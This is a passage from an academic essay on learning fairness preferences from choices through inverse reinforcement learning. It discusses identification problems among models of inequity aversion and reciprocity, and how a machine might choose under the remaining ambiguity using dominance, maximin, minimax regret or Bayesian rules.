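They then fitted a hierarchical inverse Q-learning model. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) had developed this method in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* for animals whose goals may change over time, such as mice exploring a labyrinth. Each "intention" is a separate reward function, and the animal or person switches between intentions at random, with fixed probabilities. In the public goods version, the state is the others' average contribution and the action is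 the player's own contribution. Both have five levels, so each intention is a table of 25 rewards.

The algorithm estimates how likely each intention was to be active in each round, then fits each intention's reward table to the choices that probably came from that intention. It repeats these two steps until the results converge. To fit a table, it uses the logit rule to turn choice frequencies into differences in value between actions, then subtracts the expected value of future rounds. The resulting equations relate each action's reward to the average reward of the other actions in the same state. The equations still hold if the same constant is added to every reward in a state, so the choices do not determine how much a person likes being in a generous group.

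Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions because moving from one to two improved predictions on held-out data the most. But it also worsened BIC by 75 points, so they would have chosen a single intention if they had used BIC alone.

The algorithm returns unlabelled intentions, so the researchers inspected the results and called one cooperative and the other defective. Within each cluster, the cooperative intention was the one whose probability peaked most often when contributions peaked. Saying that someone switched to the defective intention is therefore partly another way of saying that they contributed less.

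### The people classed as switchers

In one cluster, people often moved between high and low contributions from one round to the next. Hausladen and colleagues call these 628 people (21.4% of participants) switchers, and regard switching as a distinct way of making decisions rather than as noise.

The evidence for this distinction is weak. In the switcher clusters, the estimated chance of changing intention between rounds is 39% to 48%. At 50%, the current intention would not help predict the next one, and the model would make the same predictions as a model with one fixed intention, in which the person randomly contributes a lot in some rounds and a little in others. The switchers' contributions were also only weakly correlated with their group's, at 0.14, compared with 0.41 for other people.

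Switchers made up 41% of participants in 7-round games, 34% in 10-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people experiment at first and settle down later. But the 7-round games, which supplied 73% of all switchers, had groups of 10 to 100 people, while most of the longer games had groups of three to five. Short games also make random behaviour look less persistent. In a series of seven random numbers, the measured correlation between consecutive numbers averages about −0.14, so random behaviour in a short game is more likely to fall below the study's cut-off of 0.15.

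The clusters overlap. About 27% of people in the 10-round games were closer to another cluster than to their own, and the switchers were, on average, no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

### Preference, belief or strategy

Mathematically, an intention is a preference, because it is a reward function. But the model's state does not include the number of rounds remaining, a person's own earlier contributions or what they expect from others. If any of these affects behaviour, the model may represent its effect as a change of intention.

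In some public goods games, contributing a token costs the player half a token on balance. A player with beta = 0.6 who expects everyone else to give 10 tokens will also give 10, because each token given narrows their lead by one, which is worth 0.6 to them and outweighs the half token lost. If they come to expect nothing from the others, they will give nothing. The model may record a switch from cooperation to defection, although only the player's belief has changed.

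A selfish person may instead contribute early to keep others contributing, then stop near the end. One of the six clusters fits this pattern, which Hausladen and colleagues interpret as farsighted free riding. These people follow a strategy, and their preferences never change. People in another cluster contribute almost everything until they suddenly stop, which can happen at any point in the game. They may have planned to punish the first disappointment, lost faith in the group, or withdrawn their concern for people who behaved badly, as in Charness and Rabin's model.

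Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking people each round what they expect others to contribute, then adding their answers and the number of remaining rounds to the state. If people still seemed to switch, changing preferences or noise would be more plausible.

Even a stable intention would not show which fairness model is right. Suppose a reciprocator in the same game gets a satisfaction of 0.6 per token contributed, up to the amount the others gave last time. If the inequity-averse person expects the others to repeat their last contributions, the two people's rewards for giving up to that amount differ by a number that depends only on the state. In a large group, where one person hardly affects what the others do next, contributions in that range would hardly distinguish the two. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that different motives may produce similar contribution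 paths.

### Sharing onions with a computer

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, also fitted IRL to human behaviour. They asked 300 US adults to play a cooking game alongside a computer-controlled chef. In the first and third rounds, the human had the easier side of the kitchen and could give up time to pass onions to the other chef. In the second round, the two chefs swapped sides.

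In the first round, the 110 Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and the 190 White participants shared 0.14. The reward functions that Oliveira and colleagues learned from the two groups reflected this difference, with a higher value on an onion lying on the bridge between the kitchens when the data came from Latino participants. Group averages are poor predictors of how much an individual shared, since ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

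The value of an onion on the bridge does not identify why the person on the easier side shares. They could be acting out of altruism, to narrow an unfair lead, or because the other chef kept calling for help.

The third round provides some evidence of reciprocity. People whose computer partner had helped them in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those whose partner had not helped shared about as much as before. The kitchen was the same in the first and third rounds, so a fixed reward that depends only on the visible kitchen cannot explain the increase. Those who received help may have wanted to repay it, but they may also have learned that sharing was expected.

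### Fairness between groups

Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a different kind of fairness, that of a decision-maker who classifies people, as an admissions board does. The decision-maker has no payoff of their own at stake, so the method cannot estimate alpha, beta or theta. The reward is instead a weighted sum of accuracy and measures such as demographic parity, which is highest when two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The demonstrations in the experiments came from fairness algorithms, not people.

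The algorithm repeatedly finds the best classifier for its current weights, then adjusts the weights to favour the expert's results over those of every classifier so far. When the expert aimed for demographic parity, the algorithm learned a prominent weight for that measure. Weights learned from Massachusetts data produced classifiers for Mississippi that usually came closer to the expert's fairness than direct imitation did.

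Blandin and Kash acknowledge that different rewards can explain the same decisions. One example resembles the confound between inequity aversion and concern for poorer people. As long as one group has the lower rate of positive decisions, a weight on parity has the same effect as a weight on raising that group's rate and an equal weight on lowering the other's, and the algorithm uses both rates as features. An expert who wants parity would stop once the rates were equal, while one who favours the first group would continue.

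Blandin and Kash also had to avoid mistaking the expert's ignorance for preference. The algorithm is given the correct answer for every person in the data, which the expert did not have. Without a correction, it would treat the expert's errors as deliberate, so they require its classifiers to ignore the correct answers too. Proposers' mistaken beliefs in the ultimatum game call for a similar correction.

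### Fitting inequity aversion directly

None of these studies estimates alpha and beta from human play. A researcher could do so by giving the reward function the Fehr-Schmidt form instead of leaving its form open. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) developed fast algorithms to find payoff parameters that make observed play an equilibrium, but applied them to markets rather than fairness.

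In a long game, the state would also have to record who has earned more so far. Mohamed and colleagues do this for their simulated agents with a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. The researcher would have to decide how quickly past earnings lose weight, since someone who ignores old inequalities can behave like someone with a lower alpha.

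## When the ambiguity changes what a machine should do

The identification problems in economics and IRL lead to an argument about how far a machine could rely on a fairness utility learned from choices:

1. The machine learns a person's fairness utility from their choices.
2. Several models of fairness fit those choices equally well.
3. These models rank some of the actions open to the machine differently.
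4. The choices alone therefore do not settle how the machine should act.

The argument takes for granted that the machine should do whatever the person's utility function ranks highest, which some economists and philosophers dispute.

### A division produced by chance

Suppose the machine acts for someone who refuses $2 out of $10 in ultimatum games, and two models fit these refusals equally well. In one, the person is inequity-averse with alpha = 0.5. In the other, the person is a retaliator with sigma = 0 and theta = 0.5. A retaliator puts a negative weight on a richer person's payoff only after that person misbehaves, such as by making a stingy offer.

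Now a random device produces (8, 2), and the machine can keep this division or destroy all the money. Nobody has misbehaved, so theta has no effect.

| Outcome | Value if inequity-averse | Value if a retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), offered by a proposer | −1 | −1 |
| (8, 2), produced by chance | −1 | 2 |
| (7, 3), produced by chance | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1), produced by chance | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

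The inequity-averse person would want the machine to destroy everything, including the other person's $8, while the retaliator would want to keep the $2. Both are realistic possibilities, since responders refuse random offers less often than offers from people but still refuse some. If the machine could take the less drastic step of replacing the chance division with (1, 1), it should do so for the inequity-averse person but not for the retaliator.

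### Can better data or a larger model settle it?

The machine could ask the person what they would do with an (8, 2) division made by chance. A few answers would probably distinguish these two models, so the argument is weak when the machine can ask about the decision it faces. But a competitive person would also destroy the division, and none of these answers would show whether the person wants to help someone poorer.

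Skalse and Abate think that ambiguity and misspecification will never completely disappear from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They add that the ambiguity matters much less if the aim is only to imitate someone.

Large records of everyday behaviour could be even less informative than ultimatum games. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, shows that under certain conditions people's choices look self-centred whatever their distributional preferences. Roughly, each person's choices must have a negligible effect on everyone else, and their concern about the overall distribution must not change how they rank their own options. Someone who wants higher taxes to reduce inequality may still shop and choose their working hours exactly as a selfish person would. A machine that learned from those choices would be a poor guide to the tax policy this person wants.

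Using a single model that includes the others, such as Charness and Rabin's, is another remedy, but it moves the ambiguity into the parameters because the refusals identify only theta − sigma. Keeping the chance division is worth 2 + 6 × sigma, which could be anything from −1 to 2 if sigma is between −0.5 (the inequity-averse person) and 0 (the retaliator).

A machine that initially treated every sigma in that range as equally likely would value the division at 0.5 on average and keep it. One that initially treated a sigma of −0.5 as three times as likely as a sigma of 0, and ruled out all other values, would value the division at −0.25 on average and destroy it. More refusals would not change what either machine does.

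The models may agree on every decision the machine will face. When chance divides $10, for example, the inequity-averse person and the retaliator both want to keep any division that gives them more than $2.50. If the machine only answers proposals, or only receives moderately unequal divisions, it can act without knowing which model is right. But its designers would have to check that all the models that fit the data agree, not just these two. A machine that allocates money itself will also produce divisions that no human proposer has chosen, so ultimatum games contain no examples of them.

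### Predicting choices and measuring welfare

Two models can also predict the same choices but imply different gains for the person choosing. Suppose the machine can change the chance division from (8, 2) to (5, 5). Both models predict that the person will usually choose the equal division. The change raises the person's utility by 6 if they are inequity-averse and by 3 if they are a retaliator, while the other person loses $3. If the other person cares only about money and a dollar counts equally for everyone, a machine that adds up gains and losses should make the change for an inequity-averse person but would be indifferent if the person is a retaliator.

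In that example, further choices could reveal the size of the gain. *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2022) describes a problem that more choices of the same kind cannot solve. It uses a 2007 experiment that offered households in eleven Kenyan villages insecticide-treated bednets at randomly assigned prices. Households were more likely to buy a net if more of their neighbours did. They may have wanted to conform, learned from their neighbours that nets were useful, or feared that their neighbours' nets would drive mosquitoes towards anyone without one.

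In the model, when the share of neighbours who buy rises from 0 to 1, the utility of buying changes by B and the utility of not buying changes by N. Households compare the two options, so these effects influence their choices only through B − N. Purchase data can therefore identify this difference but not B or N separately.

Suppose B − N is 2 and a subsidy raises the share of neighbours who buy by 15 percentage points, figures close to those in the study. Apart from the benefit of the lower price, the changes in utility could be any of these:

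| Effect of neighbours' purchases | B | N | Change for a buyer | Change for a non-buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying becomes more attractive | 2 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Both options change equally | 1 | −1 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Not buying becomes less attractive | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.30 |

All three rows predict the same purchases. If nets also protect the neighbours, N could be positive, and then everyone would gain.

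In ordinary demand models, economists can set the utility of not buying to zero, because a change in price doesn't affect people who buy nothing. Here the subsidy does affect them, because it changes how many of their neighbours buy.

Bhattacharya and colleagues considered a subsidy that would cut the price of a net from 250 to 50 shillings for about the poorest 27% of households. A calculation that ignores neighbours' effects on each other implies that these households would gain about 53 shillings on average and that nobody else would gain or lose. With those effects included, the other households may lose a lot, because they would still face the high price while more of their neighbours had nets. The bounds on the average gain across all households include zero, so we cannot tell from the purchases whether households would benefit overall. Assuming that B and N are equal and opposite,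 or that one of them is zero, would give a single estimate, but we cannot test those assumptions with purchase data. The researchers suggest surveying people about the reasons for their actions.

The same ambiguity can affect fairness. Someone may donate more when their colleagues do because they enjoy taking part, or because they feel ashamed to be the only one who keeps their money. A campaign that persuades the colleagues to give would change this person's donations equally in both cases, but it would make them better off if they enjoy taking part and could make them worse off if they feel ashamed. Even a machine that predicted donations perfectly could not determine from those predictions whether the campaign was good for them.

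### Should envy and spite count?

Even a perfectly identified utility function may not be one that a machine should act on. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences. A person's behaviour reveals their manifest preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotions. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Someone who refuses $2 in a burst of anger may have no true preference for refusing.

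Harsanyi thought that social welfare should depend on people's true preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his utilitarian theory, moral obligations rest on general goodwill and sympathy towards other people, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of malice. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality does not count in defining social welfare.

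If alpha measures envy, a machine that followed this principle would keep the chance division of (8, 2). With the envy removed, the division is worth 2 to both the inequity-averse person and the retaliator, so the machine would make the same choice under either model.

In the ultimatum game, envy or resentment would be the only reason to refuse (8, 2), so the principle implies that the machine should accept. But if it always accepts, selfish proposers who know this will offer as little as possible. Harsanyi judged moral rules partly by the incentives they would create if everyone knew them. His theory therefore suggests that a machine could refuse stingy offers, even if resentment counts for nothing, because a known policy of refusing them leads to better ones.

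Deciding which preferences are antisocial is harder. Economists often call alpha envy, but someone who thinks inequality is unjust could have the same alpha as someone who envies the rich. Theta is also ambiguous, because people who retaliate against a stingy proposer could be acting out of resentment or trying to enforce a norm. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, in which people punish someone for violating a social norm. A machine can often predict what people will do without knowing their motives, but it would need to know those motives to apply Harsanyi's rule.

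Refusing to act on a preference also differs from preventing someone else from acting on it. Harsanyi wrote in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that we have no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but no right to forcibly stop them from drinking. Similarly, a machine could decline to destroy the money without stopping the person from doing so. The analogy is imperfect, because destroying the money would also cost someone else $8, which is a stronger reason to intervene.

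### Counting people twice

In a note to the same paper, Harsanyi went further and excluded all "external preferences" from social welfare. These are preferences about other people's lives, so they include benevolent preferences as well as malicious ones.

One argument for excluding benevolence is that including it counts some people's welfare more than once. Suppose a machine can give $1 to Ben or Carl, who would benefit equally. Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's payoff and none on Carl's. Giving the dollar to Carl adds 1 to total utility, while giving it to Ben adds 1.5 because Ann cares about him. A machine that maximizes total utility therefore gives the dollar to Ben.

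The machine could avoid this by counting only what each person gets out of their own life. It could still use preferences as evidence, since Ng (1999) notes that maximising people's preferences may usually be the best practical way to maximise their happiness.

Hostility creates the opposite problem. If 101 onlookers each put a weight of −0.01 on Ben's payoff, and Ann's concern is left out, giving him $1 lowers total utility by 0.01. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority wants to remove a small minority. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that nobody's prejudice is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang replies that the prejudice need not be unusually intense if enough people share it.

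The chance division shows that intensity can matter too. Suppose the machine adds the two people's utilities, and the person with $8 cares only about money. If the other person has an alpha of 0.5, keeping the division is worth 8 − 1 = 7. But if alpha is 4, as Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 10% of people, it is worth 8 − 22 = −14, so the machine should destroy everything.

### The case for counting social preferences

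Many economists still object to leaving social preferences out. Fehr and Charness, whom Manski quotes, argue that economists who want to respect people's preferences should not compute the best policy as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. Manski also wants social welfare functions to reflect people's actual preferences, including those for equity. He acknowledges that this may require counting unattractive preferences, since some people want more inequality or favour discrimination against certain groups.

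Ignoring social preferences can also prevent changes that everyone wants. Suppose Ann has $10 and Ben has nothing, and the machine can take $5 from Ann and give Ben $4, with the other dollar lost. If Ann has a beta of 0.6, her utility rises from 4 to 4.4. Ben gains too, so both want the transfer. A machine that maximized the sum of their own payoffs would block it, because the total falls from $10 to $9.

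Excluding objectionable preferences can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell claim that any measure of social welfare that depends on more than people's utilities will violate the principle in some cases. Chang answers that a theory can exclude objectionable preferences when people disagree and still give priority to unanimous agreement. He acknowledges that this breaks some technical conditions that theorists sometimes impose on social welfare functions, but considers those conditions too restrictive.

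Under Chang's approach, Ann's transfer could go ahead because both people want it. If the person with $2 wants to destroy the (8, 2) division that chance produced out of envy, the machine should keep the division, because the other person wants their $8 and the envy does not count. But if the person with $2 sincerely believes that luck should not make one person richer than another, it is harder to justify ignoring their preference, even though they would make the same choices as the envious person.

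## Choosing well when several fairness models remain

A machine may have to act before anyone knows which fairness model is right. It can keep every model that fits the choice data and compare its actions under each of them. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a decision-maker need not accept one hypothesis and reject the rest. Scientists often pick one of the models that fit, usually the simplest, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

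Suppose it acts for a person whose sigma lies between −1/3 and 1/15, the interval that two earlier choices left open. It has to choose between an equal division, (400, 400), and an unequal one, (760, 460), which gives both people more money. The equal division is worth 400 at every sigma. The unequal division is worth

760 × sigma + 460 × (1 − sigma) = 460 + 300 × sigma,

which runs from 360 to 480.

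### Dominance

Write U(a, m) for the utility of action a under m, where m is any member of the identified set. Action a dominates action b if

U(a, m) ≥ U(b, m) for every m, with a strict inequality for at least one m.

For example, the equal division (400, 400) dominates (750, 350), which is worth at most 377 for any sigma in the interval. If the true model is in the set, the machine loses nothing by discarding dominated actions. But neither (400, 400) nor (760, 460) dominates the other.

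Chambers and Echenique (2022), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, show which comparisons dominance can settle under very weak assumptions. They use a person's choices from several budgets to test whether one bundle is better than another under every increasing, concave utility function that fits those choices. (With a concave function, a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their utilities.) Roughly, a bundle passes the test if it is a mixture of bundles that the choices rank above the other one.

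The test also works for dictator games with a price of giving. Suppose a dictator has $10, and each dollar given up is worth $1 to the recipient. The dictator gives $2 and keeps $8, choosing (2, 8). With $8, and each dollar given up worth $2, the dictator gives $4 and keeps $4, choosing (8, 4). Both times (6, 3) was available with money to spare. The dictator must therefore prefer the midpoint of the two choices, (5, 6), to (6, 3), even without having faced that comparison. However, the choices do not rank (5, 6) against (6, 5), and Chambers and Echenique say that rankings inferred this way are typically highly incomplete. Their method also assumes that a higher payoff for either person is never bad, so it is unsuitable for someone who may be envious.

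### Maximin, minimax regret and averaging

When several undominated actions remain, the machine needs another rule to choose among them. Manski calls the usual rules reasonable rather than optimal, since no rule can guarantee the best action when the truth is unknown.

Maximin selects the action with the highest worst-case utility:

choose a to maximise [min over m of U(a, m)].

Minimax regret starts from the shortfall between an action and the best one available under the same model:

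regret(a, m) = [max over b of U(b, m)] − U(a, m),

choose a to minimise [max over m of regret(a, m)].

A Bayesian gives each member of the set a probability p(m) and averages:

choose a to maximise [sum over m of p(m) × U(a, m)].

| Sigma | Value of (400, 400) | Value of (760, 460) | Regret from (400, 400) | Regret from (760, 460) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 400 | 360 | 0 | 40 |
| −0.2 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
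| 0 | 400 | 460 | 60 | 0 |
| 1/15 | 400 | 480 | 80 | 0 |

Maximin selects the equal division because its worst-case value is 400, compared with 360 for the unequal division. Minimax regret selects the unequal division because its largest regret is 40, compared with 80 for the equal division.

For the Bayesian, the unequal division is worth 460 + 300 × (average sigma), so it is the better choice if the average is above −0.2. With a uniform prior, the average is −0.13 and the unequal division is worth 420. With a prior that puts probability 3/4 on a sigma of −1/3 and 1/4 on a sigma of 1/15, the average is −0.23 and the unequal division is worth 390, so it is the worse choice. The person's two choices give no reason to prefer one prior over the other. The Bayesian might base a prior on other people's choices, but Epper and colleagues' Swiss comparison suggests that data from students and from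 the general population would lead to very different priors.

A uniform prior is not neutral either. If sigma is uniform, the equal division has a 33% chance of being better. If the ratio of the two welfare weights, sigma/(1 − sigma), is uniform instead, the chance is 26%. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) found a similar problem in IRL. Giving equal weight to every reward function within fixed limits makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed. They construct priors that treat the policies a person might demonstrate evenly, and show that a machine can then plan with a single average reward function, much as the Bayesian here needs only the average sigma. Their priors remove an unintended bias but contain no evidence about what the person wants.

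### Mixing the two actions

A machine that minimises regret can lower its maximum expected regret by randomising. If it selects the unequal division with probability 2/3, its expected regret is 2/3 × 40 = 26.7 at one end of the interval and 1/3 × 80 = 26.7 at the other. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) likewise recommends randomising the choice of treatment when the possible gain ranges from negative to positive. If randomising is not allowed, the rule is to treat when the bounds on the gain add up to more than zero. Here the gain from the unequal division lies between −40 and 80, which add up to 40, so the rule selects the unequal division.

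When the machine chooses for many people, it can instead give different people different divisions. If its only information about 300 people is that each has a sigma in this interval, it can give 200 of them the unequal division. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski points out that such a split gives everyone the same chance beforehand but treats equals unequally afterwards. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards, though they accept random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. A person who cares about fairness may also care about equal treatment afterwards, which the utility function in the example leaves out.

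### The units of regret

Regret compares utilities across models, but choices do not determine the scale for comparing them. This example uses only the two ends of the interval, sigma = −1/3 and sigma = 1/15. If we multiply every utility at sigma = −1/3 by three and divide the precision parameter lambda by three, the predicted choices stay the same. But the regret from the unequal division rises from 40 to 120, so minimax regret now selects the equal division. Maximin switches from the equal division to the unequal one, because the worst case for the unequal division is now 480, at sigma = 1/15, while the worst case for the equal division is still 400.

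Maximin is also sensitive to constants added to the utilities. Adding 200 to every utility at sigma = −1/3 makes it select the unequal division, although the addition favours neither action. Regret is unaffected because the constant cancels, which is an advantage in IRL, where behaviour often doesn't determine such constants. Neither change affects dominance.

Some scales are easier to defend than others. The table sets the value of an extra unit of money for both people to 1. If the value of an extra unit for the decider alone is set to 1 instead, the largest regrets are 30 for the unequal division and 86 for the equal one, and the decision is the same. Choosing a scale is harder when reward functions can take any form. Lazzati and Metelli show that worst-case regret is infinite for every policy unless the researcher limits the size of the rewards, and they note that nobody knows what bias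 a particular limit introduces.

Manski's work with Sanstad and DeCanio avoids much of this problem by using minimax regret to choose a climate policy when several climate models might be correct. The models predict different consequences of emissions, but the planner values costs and damage in the same way under all of them. Fairness models differ in the values themselves, so someone has to choose a common unit.

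### Asking first

The machine may also be able to ask the person a question before it acts. The two divisions tie at a sigma of −0.2, so the best question is one whose answer changes there. The machine could ask about the decision itself, or about (400, 400) and (700, 450), which also tie at −0.2. Someone who picks (700, 450) has a sigma of at least −0.2, so the machine should choose the unequal division for them and the equal one for someone who picks (400, 400), which leaves no regret in either case.

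A question that reveals only the sign of sigma is less useful, as the table shows. Each row pairs (400, 400) with a different alternative, assuming the person answers without error. The last column is the average gain for a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

| Alternative to (400, 400) | Answer changes at | Largest regret after the answer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (750, 400) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
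| (740, 440) | −0.13 | 20 | 5 |
| (700, 450) | −0.2 | 0 | 6.7 |

If the first question shows that sigma is positive, the unequal division is certainly better. If it shows that sigma is negative, the unequal division still has the smaller largest regret, 40 compared with 60 for the equal one. The machine therefore chooses the unequal division either way. The second question cuts the interval in half, which is the most efficient way to learn sigma, but it can still leave the machine unsure what to do.

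The value of asking also depends on the decision rule. The best question is worth 6.7 units to a Bayesian with a uniform prior and 40 to a machine that minimises regret without randomising. It is worth nothing to a maximin machine, because the worst case yields 400 with or without the answer.

Real answers are noisy. At Charness and Rabin's estimated precision of about 0.015 per unit, someone with a sigma of −1/3 would give the wrong answer to the (700, 450) question 38% of the time. The majority of 101 independent answers would be right about 99% of the time, but few people would put up with so many questions. People whose sigma is closer to −0.2 would make more mistakes, although those mistakes would matter less to them.

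In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) tested decision-focused questions in problems with many unknown rewards. Each question asks whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some amount, and the answer halves the range for that reward. One strategy is to always ask about the reward with the widest range. Another is to weight each range by how often the current best policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, takes the corresponding action.

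In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the weighted strategy reduced the largest possible regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. Asking about the widest range cut the uncertainty to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the weighted strategy's questions covered only 12% of the state-action pairs, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions. Simulated users answered every question correctly, so these results give little evidence of how well the strategy would work when people make mistakes.

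*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a related conclusion for a machine that asks the person no questions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning what to do, and whose average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time. A machine that copies the person's latest action in each situation will eventually choose almost as well as possible, but no method is guaranteed to recover the person's reward function. Copying works only in situations the person has already faced, so it would not help with a new kind of division.

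### When the bounds are estimates

In practice, researchers estimate the ends of the interval from limited data. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, calculate each action's largest regret for any given bounds. They then average that figure over the sampling uncertainty in the bounds and choose the action with the lowest average. Because they use the largest regret within the bounds, they don't need a prior over the unidentified parameter.

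They prove that this rule is optimal in large samples by their criterion, and that plugging in the best estimates of the bounds can be worse. Suppose the gain from the unequal division is at most 80. Two experiments each imply a lower limit on the gain, estimated at −82 with a standard error of 10, and the higher of the two true limits applies. The plug-in calculation gives −82 + 80 = −2, so the machine would select the equal division. But the higher of two uncertain numbers is, on average, above the average of either one. Here it averages about −76, which makes the sum positive, so the machine would select the unequal division.

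The two rules can lead to different policies. Christensen and colleagues used 14 randomised trials of job-training programmes to decide whether to offer training to young Germans in 2010. Their rule led to offering it to both men and women, while the plug-in rule led to offering it only to women. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) studies similar problems with rules that may treat only a fraction of the population.

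### Robust policies from learned rewards

IRL researchers have developed comparable methods for sets of reward functions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the output whose worst-case error over the set is smallest, and use that error to judge whether the data are good enough for the task. If the error is too large, they recommend collecting more data or accepting a weaker guarantee.

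Suppose the machine has to report how much better the unequal division is. The answer lies between −40 and 80, so reporting the midpoint, 20, limits the error to 60. Picking an arbitrary sigma that fits could lead to an error of 120. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulation, six pieces of feedback were consistent with any preference strength between −0.62 and 1.02. Their algorithm reported 0.20, and the true value was 0.39. Its worst-case error was 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback.

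More demonstrations can also shrink the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines behaviour from several people who all make mistakes, and shows that the set of possible rewards never grows as demonstrations are added. This helps identify a fairness model only if the demonstrators have the same fairness preferences. Combining the choices of an envious person and an altruist could rule out both of their true utilities.

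Brown, Niekum and Petrik take a position between averaging and the worst case. Their 2020 paper, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, maximises

w × (average performance) + (1 − w) × (average performance in the worst cases),

where the worst cases are a chosen share, such as 5%, of the probability over reward functions. With a uniform prior on sigma, the unequal division is worth 420 on average and 363 in the worst 5% of cases. A machine using this rule selects it if w is above 0.65.

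In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a demonstration showed that a person preferred white squares to red ones but not by how much. The policy that was best on average took a shortcut through the red squares. The most cautious policy, when performance was measured relative to the demonstrator's, avoided them completely. Their method outperformed both a purely worst-case method and a standard IRL method. However, they scored all the policies on the reward distribution that their method had optimised for, which gave it an advantage. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to continuous tasks in which the effects of actions on the environment are unknown.

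### Too much caution

Critics say worst-case methods make machines useless. Brown and colleagues give the examples of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

Maximin can be just as extreme about fairness. Suppose the unequal division is (2400, 899), which is worth 399 at a sigma of −1/3 and 999 at a sigma of 1/15. Maximin still selects (400, 400), risking a loss of 599 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret selects the unequal division, so the objection is much weaker against it. Regan and Boutilier found that questions guided by minimax regret soon led to better worst-case values than questions guided by maximin, because they resolved the uncertainty that mattered.

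Caution makes more sense when a mistake can't be undone and the machine can ask later. The machine can then keep the equal division for now, if the other offer will remain available.

### A veto for the most envious model

When every option leaves the person behind or level, utility never falls as sigma rises, so the lowest sigma is always the worst case. A maximin machine would therefore choose as if sigma were known to be −1/3, regardless of what the other models imply.

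The models in an identified set are rival descriptions of one person, and at most one of them is true. The fairness argument for giving priority to the worst-off person therefore doesn't justify protecting the worst case across these models.

Minimax regret gives the most envious model less influence on the decision. If the difference in utility between two actions is linear in sigma and randomising is not allowed, it selects the action that would be better at the midpoint of the interval, −0.13. An extreme model can still change the decision by moving the midpoint. If the lower end of the interval were −0.5 instead of −1/3, the largest regret from the unequal division would be 90, and the machine would select the equal division. The researcher should therefore check whether the decision depends on a model with little support. A Bayesian can give such a model a low probability, but then has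 to justify that probability.

If envy should not count at all, as Harsanyi argued, the machine can treat any negative sigma as zero. The unequal division is then worth at least 460 and dominates the equal one.

### When the set omits the truth

These guarantees all depend on the true model being in the set. Suppose the person chose (800, 200) over (0, 0) by mistake and has a sigma of −0.5. The machine calculates that the unequal division has a regret of at most 40, but the actual regret is 90.

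Worst-case training has similar limits. An agent may learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that minimising the largest expected regret prevents this, but only within the range of environments the designers specified.

Enlarging the set makes it more likely to contain the true model, but it also makes maximin more cautious and leaves fewer actions dominated. The researcher can instead test the set with questions for which all its models predict the same answer. For example, they all predict that the person will choose (400, 400) over (750, 350), so if the person repeatedly chooses (750, 350), the set is wrong. A machine that asks only the questions most useful for its next decision would never ask this one, because the predicted answer is the same under every model in the set.
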